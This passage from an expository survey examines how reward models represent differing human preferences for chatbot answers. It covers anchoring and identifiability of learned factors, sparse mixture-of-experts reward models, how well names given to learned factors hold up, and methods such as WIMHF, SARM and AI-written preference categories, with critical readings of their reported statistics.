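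Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, noted that reference legislators are hard to choose when there are several dimensions, particularly if researchers have only a vague idea of what the dimensions are. He preferred to anchor the bills, which means picking a vote that is clearly about one subject and assuming that it separates legislators on the first dimension but not the second. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) describes a similar scheme, with a pattern of zeros across several votes, but instead fixes the positions of legislators chosen to make the map easy to interpret.

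Anchored bills have a practical equivalent for chatbots, because developers can write their own pairs of answers. They could write two answers that differ only in length and require the pair to have a gap of one on factor 1 and zero on every other factor. A pair that differs only in formality would do the same for factor 2. One such pair per factor would fix the axes completely. Developers could also use artificial raters, such as one who always picks the longer answer.

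The meaning of each dimension then depends entirely on its anchors. Kennedy and Helms disagreed about taxes, civil rights and foreign policy, so a dimension anchored on them mixes all three. If the longer answer in an anchor pair is also friendlier, factor 1 partly measures friendliness. Once every dimension has an anchor with a known subject, the basis is close to a list of named attributes. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) explicitly ties each extra dimension to a political issue and uses the text of a bill to decide which dimensions apply, to avoid having to "posit higher dimensions and then hope that they will correspond to known issues".

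### Measured attributes plus one unmeasured score

Economists who study why people buy one product over another have used both kinds of basis. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), described cars by characteristics anyone can look up, such as size and fuel economy, and let buyers differ in how much they cared about each. They knew that the list was incomplete, so they added one more number for each car to stand for everything unmeasured, such as style or reputation. Adapted to responses, and leaving out price, the formula would be

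r_u = w_u · (measured attributes) + ξ

where ξ is a learned score for the response and has no personal weight. Everyone values ξ equally, so it can't trade places with a measured attribute on which people differ.

One ambiguity remains, because we could add half of every response's verbosity to its ξ and subtract 0.5 from everyone's weight on verbosity without changing any choice. Resolving it requires an assumption, and economists usually assume that the unmeasured part, ξ, is unrelated to the measured characteristics other than price. That is doubtful for chatbot answers, where unmeasured quality probably correlates with length. The differences between people's weights don't depend on the assumption, though, so an auditor could still tell that Ben dislikes length more than Ana does. Since ξ is the same for everyone, this design can't capture disagreement about anything outside the list.

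Other economists learned all the attributes from choices. Terry Elrod and Michael Keane, in *A Factor-Analytic Probit Model for Representing the Market Structure in Panel Data* (1995), fitted latent attributes of brands to households' repeated purchases. Ronald Goettler and Ron Shachar did the same for television shows in *Spatial Competition in the Network Television Industry* (2001), using records of what people watched, and reported that the results agreed with experts' views. These methods are close to LoRe and PReF, and they also need extra restrictions on the axes. But a map of shows is easier to interpret because there are few shows and everyone knows what they are, so a factor that separates comedies from news programs is easy to name. Most chatbot responses are new, so a developer has to guess a factor's meaning from samples.

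### A triangle with empty corners

LoRe requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and to add up to one. This rule excludes most changes of axes, but it still allows more than one basis. Eldagla and colleagues write that the model loses identifiability without the rule, which suggests, incorrectly, that the rule is enough to fix the axes.

We can picture three basis rewards as the corners of a triangle and users as dots inside it, each a weighted average of the corners. If all the dots are in the middle, with none near a corner, we could rotate the triangle, stretch it or double its size and still have it contain them all. Each user would then be a weighted average of the new corners, with the same reward as before because the dots haven't moved. People's choices can be used to locate the dots, but not to determine which triangle was the original.

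More than one triangle can describe Ben, who has a weight of 0.5 on correctness and −0.8 on verbosity. The one used earlier had corners at (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), but a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0) also contains both him and Ana.

| Triangle | Ben's blend |
|---|---|
| First | 50% correct answers, 5% long and wrong answers, 45% short and wrong answers |
| Second | 5% long and correct answers, 45% short and correct answers, 50% wrong answers |

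Both blends give Ben exactly the same rewards, but his largest weight is on correct answers in one and on wrong answers in the other.

To get a single answer, we need a rule for choosing among triangles, and the natural one is to take the smallest. This recovers the original triangle if each corner has a user who cares only about that corner's basis reward, because any triangle that contains those three users contains the whole original triangle. It can also work without them if enough users lie along the edges, far out towards the corners. If the users instead fill a circle, the smallest triangles around them are equilateral and can be rotated to any angle without changing size, so this rule, like varimax, doesn't give a single answer.

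LoRe's published objective has no such rule. LoRe also computes weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so every fitted user lies strictly inside the triangle. A corner can therefore always be moved slightly without leaving any user outside. The constraint makes profiles look like percentages, which invites people to interpret them, but the percentages are still partly arbitrary.

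### Pushing the weights into the corners

If no one is at the corners, a developer can add a penalty that pushes people there. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a mixture-of-experts reward model, with prompts in place of people. Each "expert" is a learned direction that scores responses, so it is one dimension of a basis. A small network called the router weights the experts according to the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does for named attributes.

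The researchers froze an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and trained only the experts and the router, adding three penalties to the usual loss on choices:

1. **Sparse routing.** The first penalty is lowest when a prompt gives all its weight to one expert and highest when it divides the weight equally.
2. **Balance.** Sending every prompt to the same expert would satisfy the first penalty, so the second is lowest when the experts get equal weight on average across a batch of prompts.
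3. **Diversity.** For each comparison, every expert has its own reward gap between the two responses. The third penalty is the average squared correlation between experts' gaps, so two experts that always agree add to the loss.

They first tested this on votes from Reddit, where the forum reveals the topic of each question. They sorted the forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained models with five experts each, without showing them the categories. To measure purity, they labeled every expert with its most common category on one set of prompts, then took the 50 test prompts where the model gave that expert the most weight and counted how many belonged to that category. Specialization is an expert's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category.

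| | Without penalties | With all three penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Specialization, in points | −0.43 | 5.56 |
| Share of the four categories with an expert | 67% | 100% |
| Correlation between experts' gaps | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 72.9% | 70.2% |

Without penalties, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, and the experts behaved much alike. The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 points here, leaving it 2.5 points below that of MiCRo, another mixture model. On a larger collection of general preference data, they lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point.

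Purity is less impressive than it looks because 41% of the test questions were academic, so an expert with that label would score about 41% on prompts drawn at random. Purity also depends heavily on tuning. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of penalty strengths, with one run each. Among runs that used all three penalties and kept all the experts in use, purity ranged from 47.2% to 85.6%, and one run with no penalties reached 74.4%. The highest purity in the search, 92.0%, came from a model that sent nearly everything to a single expert. Purity can't detect that failure because it is measured only on each expert's top 50 prompts.

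An expert's label also doesn't show where it is better than the others. In one run that the researchers broke down by category, the router gave most of the weight on fiction to the expert that was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions. On those questions, the router often gave more weight to a weaker expert, which explains most of the lost accuracy.

### Turning the experts up and down

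To test whether the experts have the effects their labels suggest, the researchers changed the routing weights. They used a dataset in which the preferred response reverses depending on which of two attributes matters, such as clarity or creativity. The prompt named the attribute during training, but they removed this information at test time. For each attribute, they found the expert most associated with it, set that expert's weight to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and scaled the other experts' weights to make up the remainder.

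They then looked at the comparisons that the model got wrong with that expert switched off. With the expert's weight at 100%, the sparse model corrected more than 60% of them. Averaged over all four settings, it corrected 4.2 points more than the best competing model, and it made few right answers wrong. Turning up a randomly chosen expert also changed many preferences, so part of the effect comes from having experts that differ, but choosing the expert by its label added to the effect. This is better evidence than purity, although the task was easier than usual because the prompts spelled out the attributes during training.

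The penalties helped most in adapting to new tastes. The researchers froze the experts in models trained on general preference data and updated only the router, using 50 examples of one attribute at a time. Across seven attributes, accuracy rose by 25.81 points with the penalties and by 9.57 points without them. The architecture and updating method were the same, so the difference comes from the experts.

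Both models began below 50%, because the test favors traits like humor where people ordinarily prefer a sober answer. The sparse model rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, and the ordinary one from 43.9% to 53.5%, which is hardly better than guessing. With a different base model, the sparse version again led, by 80.2% to 65.9%. When the researchers trained on votes from Chatbot Arena instead, the lead shrank to half a point, and a plain ensemble of 20 reward models did slightly better than either. On five simulated users, each a blend of ten existing reward models, the sparse model gained 2.5 points while the ordinary one lost 0.7.

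So the penalties yield a basis whose parts are distinct and easier to recombine, but this doesn't establish what the parts represent. On the general preference data, the researchers had a language model describe each of 20 experts from the prompts that activated it most. Typical descriptions are "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and "requests the generation of computer code or technical scripts". Five human judges found these groups of prompts more coherent than those of the competing models, but did not rate the descriptions significantly higher.

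Nearly all the descriptions name topics or tasks. The router doesn't take the responses as input, so its weights can reflect what somebody asked but not what they liked about the answer. As with ArmoRM's gate, two people who type the same prompt get the same weights before any adaptation. After adaptation their weights may differ, but a high weight on the mathematics expert means only that the expert's way of scoring responses, which has no description, fits a person's choices, not that the person values mathematics. When the researchers adapted the model to favor innovative answers, the expert for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise gained the most weight.

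## Do names given to learned factors hold up?

An anchor or a penalty can give a learned basis a definite set of axes, but the axes are still numbered columns without names. Developers have to work out what each column rewards, usually by reading the responses that score highest and lowest on it. The name they choose is a prediction about responses they haven't read, so it can be wrong even if it fits every example they looked at.

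### Labels from the top and bottom of a list

Shenfeld and colleagues automated this kind of naming for PReF. They scored the responses in a dataset with the fitted basis and computed the scores' principal components, which don't depend on how the basis is rotated. They then showed GPT-4 the responses at the top and bottom of each component, explained that an unknown criterion had sorted them, and asked for the key property that separates the two groups.

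The researchers built seven attributes into the data: length, formality, humor, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence and how engaging a response is. The procedure recovered some of them. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match formality and length.

This was an easy case. GPT-4o wrote the responses to show specified attributes, so one might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident. It also simulated the users, each instructed to prefer two attributes from the same set. The responses therefore differed mainly in attributes that some users cared about, and the users differed in little else besides which attributes they preferred. The basis had eight dimensions, enough for all seven attributes. The researchers also knew which attributes the users had been told to prefer, so they could check the labels against them. Real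 responses differ in many ways at once, and nobody has a list of the tastes behind real people's choices.

Even so, not every attribute appeared as an axis. This may be because the attributes divided the simulated users equally, which can make the components' spreads too similar to separate them.

Lee and colleagues named their dimensions from people's choices instead. For each of eight dimensions fitted to PRISM, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read ten choices by the users closest to that dimension and wrote a label. It then used the labels to sort individual users' choices into styles. PRISM participants picked their own topics, so ten choices by similar users may share a topic as well as a taste. The same model wrote and applied the labels, so it could repeat a misreading of a dimension without anyone noticing.

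### Random directions have patterns too

Lists of extreme examples are persuasive even when the direction behind them has no particular meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences with the highest values on entry 221 of the embeddings from BERT, an older Google language model. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently given entry 221 a name that didn't fit the other two.

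Two annotators then read lists of ten sentences without knowing how each list had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists from single entries and in 82% of the lists from random directions, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Across four collections of text, each entry had 2.5 different patterns on average.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and those sentences differ from one collection to another. Reward models' embeddings also come from language models, so GPT-4 could probably have found a plausible label for a random direction in PReF's data.

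Testing a label on new examples helps, but the test needs a baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These networks rewrite an embedding as a few active features from a large learned list. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text. The researchers did this for trained language models and for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, the descriptions predicted feature activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

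These descriptions may have been correct, since features of the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which is easy to describe. But a correct description of such a feature doesn't show anything about what the model learned in training. The name of a preference factor can have the same problem. "Mentions Python" might predict the factor's scores very well even if no rater cares about Python.

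### The best of a hundred heads

For DRM, Luo and colleagues looked for factors that predict known attributes. They call each factor a head and number them from zero. Their test pairs come from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of responses meant to differ on a stated criterion, such as humor. For each attribute, they reported the best of 100 heads and compared it with an ordinary single-score reward trained on the same data.

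| Attribute | Gemma, ordinary reward | Gemma, best head | Llama, ordinary reward | Llama, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (heads 9 and 26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (head 10) |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% (head 12) | 83.8% | 91.2% (head 5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% (head 12) | 87.5% | 98.1% (head 37) |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% (head 34) | 94.0% | 96.4% (head 0) |
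| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% (head 9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (heads 7 and 37) |

The most striking result is head 9 of the Gemma model, with 96.4% on humor. The percentages for humor fit a test of 84 pairs, of which head 9 got 81 right. Picking the winner from 100 heads on so small a test inflates its score, and we can estimate by how much. A head that guesses gets 42 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of

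√(84 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.6

Luck in the selection can't explain a score of 96.4%. The best of 100 independent guessers would typically get 53 or 54 pairs right, or 64%, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The best guesser would reach 68% only about one time in twenty. Luo and colleagues' 100 heads are 50 components plus the opposite of each, but this hardly changes the estimate.

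Random guessing is too weak a baseline, though. In every pair of the humor test, the humorous answer is the right one. If humorous answers differ consistently from the others, a random direction will tend to score one side higher, so it or its opposite will get well above 50%. Luo and colleagues also tried 100 random heads, weighted to fit five example pairs. One version got 90.7% on humor with the Gemma model, against 97.5% for DRM's heads weighted the same way. A fairer baseline for head 9 would be the best single head out of 100 random ones, which could score far above 64%.

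The name "humor" is also too specific for the evidence. Head 9 tied for first on user-friendliness, so it may reward a casual, chatty tone that GPT-4 Turbo uses in both kinds of answer. In the Llama model, one of the two best heads for humor was also the best for linguistic creativity. Head numbers needn't match between models, since each model has its own embeddings, but humor was grouped with user-friendliness in one model and with creativity in the other. If each head captured a distinct human taste, the groupings should have been more alike.

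The table does show that the smaller model's embeddings contain a direction that separates humorous answers from others, that the model's ordinary reward makes little use of this direction, and that DRM found it without humor labels. The Llama model left less room for improvement, since its ordinary reward already got 75 of the 84 pairs right, and the best head got 80.

Names based on a few benchmarks may also stop fitting when more benchmarks are added. Earlier researchers applied principal component analysis to language models' benchmark results and named the components after topics such as reasoning and coding. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks instead of 5. Five components still explained about 97% of the variation, but most no longer had a clear topic, and one of the clearest combined mathematics with coding.

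### Eleven names for one direction

Eldagla and colleagues started with eleven named concepts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as a confident and an unconfident answer. They used the average difference between the embeddings of the two kinds of answer as the concept's direction. They then measured the cosine between this direction and RBD's population direction for Community Alignment, and compared it with the cosines of 10,000 random directions.

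Seven of the eleven concepts beat the random baseline. Confidence had the highest cosine, at 0.077, followed by helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, repetition (with a negative sign) and factuality, at 0.035. These values are small, but so is the baseline. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of

1 / √4096 = 0.016

so anything much above 0.03 is unlikely to be chance. But a concept can beat this baseline and still be a poor name for the direction. Confidence accounts for 0.077², or 0.6%, of the direction's squared length.

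The eleven concepts have a real link to people's choices. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses and refitted the model, none of them beat the baseline. DRM could hardly pass this check, because swapping choices barely changes its components.

How much each concept matters is harder to determine, because two directions with a low cosine can still produce similar scores. On Community Alignment, the population direction and the original reward model's direction have a cosine of only 0.055, but their scores have a correlation of 0.75. Correlating a concept's scores with the population direction's scores on real responses would be more informative than the cosine.

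The eleven directions also overlap so heavily that the seven concepts above the baseline can't be counted as seven separate findings. The effective rank is only 3.48 for all eleven directions and 1.54 for the five related to quality. Safety and values, for example, have almost identical cosines with the population direction (0.0297 and 0.0295). An auditor could add "harmlessness" and "responsibility" to the list and get two more similar results without learning anything new. When Eldagla and colleagues needed distinct concepts for their artificial users, they kept one concept from the quality group and added six about style. The new list of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19.

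The directions also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical prompts for six of the concepts and compared the resulting directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |
| **Mean** | **0.667** |

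When the researchers split one model's examples into halves, the two halves gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.99, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences. For repetition, the two models' directions were partly opposed, although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. Changing which model writes the examples could therefore reverse a finding that raters dislike repetition.

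Repetition is an outlier, and without it the mean is 0.85. But smaller differences also matter when the alignments are this weak. With the second model's examples, the concepts kept their order, but diversity fell below the random baseline. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging each concept's direction over several models.

### What a name has to pass

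Suppose a developer has labeled factor 2 "formality" and wants to show that label to users. Before testing the name, the developer needs to know that the same factor reappears when the model is refitted. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. A model with fewer factors may be more stable, but the developer has to check this by refitting it with new starting values and on separate halves of the raters.

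The developer should match factors between fits by their scores on a common set of responses, not by their directions, and allow for flipped signs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a feature might not reappear: the new fit may have lost the direction, or it may describe the same region of the embedding space with different axes. If the new fit returns mixtures of factors 2 and 3, their shared span is stable, but neither factor is stable enough to be named separately.

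A stable factor still needs a name that predicts its scores on new responses, and the test should include responses that aren't extreme. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests descriptions of features on a set of examples, drawing only 20% from the top of the range and the rest from all levels. Testing across the range matters even more for preference factors, because most of the responses a model scores will fall in the middle.

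The developer can also test a factor's name by deliberately changing the responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o rewrite responses along 15 named attributes, such as clarity or verbosity, and checked whether a reward model's preference flipped. If factor 2 measures formality, making a response more formal should raise its score, while making it longer or more polite should leave the score about the same. Without the second check, the developer could mistake a politeness factor for a formality factor. At least two models should write the new versions, because no model can change one attribute without affecting others.

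Finally, independent labelers should arrive at the same name. Two people, or models from different companies, could each name the factor from different samples of responses. They need to agree on what the pattern is, not just that there is one, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed that there was a pattern for most random directions. In a stricter test, someone who has never seen the factor's scores uses the name to predict which of two new responses scores higher. With a useless name, they would usually get between 40 and 60 of 100 pairs right. The developer should run the same test on names for random directions and check that "formality" does clearly better. For a basis of eight factors, this takes 800 judgments, plus another 800 for the random directions.

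## Can dimensions be found in the data and still have names?

A developer who names a learned factor must then check whether the name fits. Several newer methods put the dimension into words earlier. They find a dimension in the data, describe it in a phrase, and then test or use the phrase on new responses. They differ mainly in how they produce scores. In some, a learned feature still produces the scores and the phrase only labels it. In others, an AI scores responses by reading the phrase, so the dimension is a named attribute whose definition came from data.

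### Thirty-two differences between answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called WIMHF, which keeps the learned features. It has three steps:

1. **Find features.** Subtract the embedding of one response from the embedding of the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It rebuilds each difference, a list of 1,536 numbers, from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
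2. **Describe them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a phrase for what separates the two responses, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs, and the researchers keep the phrase that best predicts the feature on new pairs.
3. **Relate them to choices.** For each feature, fit a logistic regression that predicts raters' choices:

chance that A wins = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

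The formula includes word count because length affects choices in many datasets. β then measures what the feature adds when two answers are equally long.

A feature's value is positive when A shows more of something and negative when B does. Ordinary sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, and when the researchers tried one, it learned two features for the same concept, much as LoRe needs separate dimensions for length and brevity.

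People's choices enter only in the third step, so the features describe how responses differ, as DRM's principal components do. Unlike principal components, the features must also be sparse. Rotating the 32 features would make most of them active for most pairs, so the limit of about four active features per pair rules out most rotations. Thurstone also looked for zeros, but here training imposes them, whether or not answers really differ in only a few ways at a time.

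Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, votes from Reddit, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (comparisons of helpful and harmless answers), PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), and the mixture of comparisons used to train the open model Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, and trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset.

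The features predicted choices less well than a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, and the reward model 0.766. AUC is the chance that a model gives the first response a higher probability of winning in a random pair it won than in a random pair it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, with 93% on Chatbot Arena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. A linear model using all 1,536 entries of the embedding recovered 77%, so more of the loss comes from the embeddings than from reducing them to 32 features.

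The reward model in this comparison gives a response the same reward regardless of who is rating it. The 67% is therefore a share of what can be predicted about raters in general, and a basis could score well while missing everything they disagree about.

### What a dataset lets raters express

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the responses in a dataset differ on it, and expressed if it also predicts which response people choose. Developers can list the measurable preferences before paying for any ratings, because the method's first two steps don't use people's choices.

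PRISM and Community Alignment can measure quite different preferences, although both asked raters to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers designed to reflect different values, and these differ in content, such as whether they recommend practical steps or a change of mindset.

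The expressed preferences vary just as much. For some of the features, the table shows the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature and a rival of equal length doesn't.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
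| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. To compare datasets, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read a feature's description and decide which response in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset fitted it better. This turns the learned feature into a named attribute. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Chatbot Arena but hurts on PRISM. These datasets differ in their raters, prompts and responses, so we can't attribute the reversals to the raters alone.

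Community Alignment's raters probably rejected the answers about sustainability because they hadn't asked about it. In one pair, a person asks what to wear to a formal event, and one answer suggests renting or buying second-hand to reduce waste. In another, a person asks how to build a website, and one answer begins with the environmental impact of web hosting. The −34 doesn't necessarily mean that the raters don't care about the environment, and 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left. The feature's name is accurate, but a reward model that learned "dislikes sustainability" would penalize the subject even when someone asks about it.

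### How well do the descriptions fit?

For each description, GPT-5-mini scored 300 new pairs that covered the whole range of the feature's active values. A pair scored +1 if the description fitted the first response better, −1 if it fitted the second better, and 0 if it fitted neither. The researchers correlated these scores with the feature's values and kept descriptions whose correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

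A description can still pass the test with a weak correlation. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, at which the description accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. On Chatbot Arena, 22 of the 32 features got a description that passed. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions fit well, and they advise reading examples at several levels of a feature before relying on its name.

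Two of these 22 features have nearly the same description but different effects on the win rate. The one described as "gives terse responses" raises it by 5 points, while the one described as a brief, direct response with no extra explanation lowers it by 1 point. The features must differ in some way that these short descriptions leave out.

Another check compared the features with written explanations that some Community Alignment raters gave for their choices. WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 choices, an AI judge found that 60% of explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The judge ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a list would match a feature for prose without lists. The result shows that the features often concern what raters noticed, but it doesn't test whether the model correctly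 identifies which features they liked and which they disliked.

Finally, three outside researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices, and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. A feature counted as interpretable if its phrase was clear enough to apply to a response, so a feature with the wrong label could also qualify. None of these checks would show whether a second autoencoder, trained on other pairs, would produce the same features.

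### Building the features into the reward

WIMHF explains choices from outside. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, in a design called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on 50 million passages of web text, using the activations halfway up a Llama 3 model. They then removed the layers above that point, froze the autoencoder, and trained the lower layers and one weight per feature on 80,000 comparisons. The reward is

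r = sum over features of (activation × weight)

so each feature's contribution to a score is exact. WIMHF can't offer this, because its regressions only approximate what a separate reward model does.

The explanation is much longer, however. SARM's version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, and 192 of them can be active for one response, which is too many descriptions to read to understand a score. The descriptions can also be loose. GPT-4o described feature 60427 as being about ethical considerations, but one of the texts that activate it is an ordinary offer to answer further questions. Feature 58353, for calculations and programming, has a positive weight, but this doesn't mean that raters like mathematics, because the feature's contributions cancel if both answers to an algebra question activate it equally.

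Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a weight has the expected effect. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly moved for other responses. Under the formula, a feature's weight has no effect on the score where the feature is inactive, so the test mainly confirms that this feature is active on safe answers and seldom elsewhere.

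SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a conventional 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series scored 71.8. SARM still scored 68.4 when the researchers replaced its trained autoencoder with random numbers. The learned features help, but much of the accuracy comes from the lower layers, which can adapt to almost any features above them.

Wang and colleagues built a mixture-of-experts model that used penalties to separate its experts, and compared it with both methods on a large mixed collection of preference data. For each feature, they had an AI judge whether the feature's description fitted each of 200 examples, then correlated the AI's answers with the feature's activations.

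| | Accuracy on choices | Fit of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 83.5% | – |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 83.8% | 0.38 |

The comparison favors their own model in one respect, because its descriptions concern the topic or task of a prompt, which is easier to put into words than a difference between two answers. The collection also includes mathematics, which Movva and colleagues deliberately excluded. Still, the results fit Wang and colleagues' criticism that in both methods the autoencoder learns its features before anyone considers what people prefer, so many features may be irrelevant. On Chatbot Arena, only 7 of WIMHF's 22 described features were significantly related to choices.

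### What "89% of preference variation" counts

Another approach starts with reasons written in words rather than features in an embedding. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) uses 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o read each prompt, both answers and the winner, and listed preferences that could explain the vote, producing 4,469 different reasons. GPT-4o then sorted these in batches until 230 groups remained, and the researchers kept the 21 groups that appeared in at least 1% of votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). These add up to more than 100% because a vote could have several reasons.

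More than 89% of the 4,469 reasons fall into these 21 categories. The paper's abstract describes the categories as capturing that share of "preference variation across individuals", but the calculation doesn't use voters' identities, so it can't measure how voters differ. If every voter wanted only clear answers, and GPT-4o phrased this in a thousand ways, one category would hold all the reasons even though the voters didn't differ.

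The 89% counts each distinct reason once, so it doesn't measure how common the preferences are either. The group for conciseness contains 28 reasons, or 0.6% of the total, but appears in 15% of votes. The group for engagement contains 237 reasons and appears in 11%. GPT-4o has more ways to describe an engaging answer than a short one, and the percentage depends more on this than on how often people want either.

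Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the reasons on 50 people recruited online, who did 20 tasks each. In each task, participants saw a question, two answers and the winner, and judged why other people had preferred it. They could tick more than one of six options: the reason GPT-4o had written for that vote, four reasons taken from other votes, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers infer that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

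The test shows that people who didn't cast the votes find GPT-4o's reasons plausible, but it can't show that the reasons are correct, since nobody asked the voters. A participant who finds one of five offered reasons plausible also has little incentive to tick "other", even if the real reason is missing.

### From reasons to directions

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also start with AI-written reasons, but end with a direction in an embedding space for each dimension. Their method has five stages:

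1. Sample pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. Ask a language model, Qwen3-32B, for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have the model group the reasons and turn the main themes into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, have the model judge which of two options scores higher, or whether they are about equal, and convert the judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry rule.
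5. Fit a direction in the embedding space that predicts those scores.

After the fifth stage, scoring a new option takes one vector multiplication and no AI judge. The first four stages define a named attribute, and the fifth is close to what HelpSteer and ArmoRM do with ratings. It shares their weakness when attributes tend to occur together, as formality and length do. None of the stages uses human choices. Developers use those only when they fit a person's weights.

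Wojtowicz and colleagues built named bases for four domains and measured how much of the variance between options each one captures. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which captures the most variance possible for a basis of its size. In the table, PCA's share equals the named basis's share divided by its ratio to PCA.

| Domain | Dimensions | Variance captured | Captured by PCA | Ratio |
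|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% | 57.8% |
| Movies | 10 | 14.6% | 31% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 6.2% | 43% | 14.4% |

The apparent failure in the last row has little to do with choices between chatbot answers, because the measure describes the variance between two options drawn at random from the whole collection. Two random chatbot responses usually answer different prompts, so they might differ mainly because one is about vaccines and the other about tax returns. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, where the difference in subject mostly disappears.

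Suppose that topic accounts for 94% of the variance among randomly chosen responses and style for 6%. A basis that covers only style would capture 6% of the variance, yet it could represent everything people disagree about when both answers are on the same topic. The first principal components would describe topic. A more relevant measure would use only pairs of responses to the same prompt, though it would still show how answers differ rather than what people care about.

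Predicting choices is a better test. In experiments with people on moral dilemmas and movies, the named basis predicted held-out choices at least as well as principal components did, while explaining about half as much variance. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run such an experiment on chatbot responses, so we can't judge from the 6.2% figure whether the basis is good or poor.

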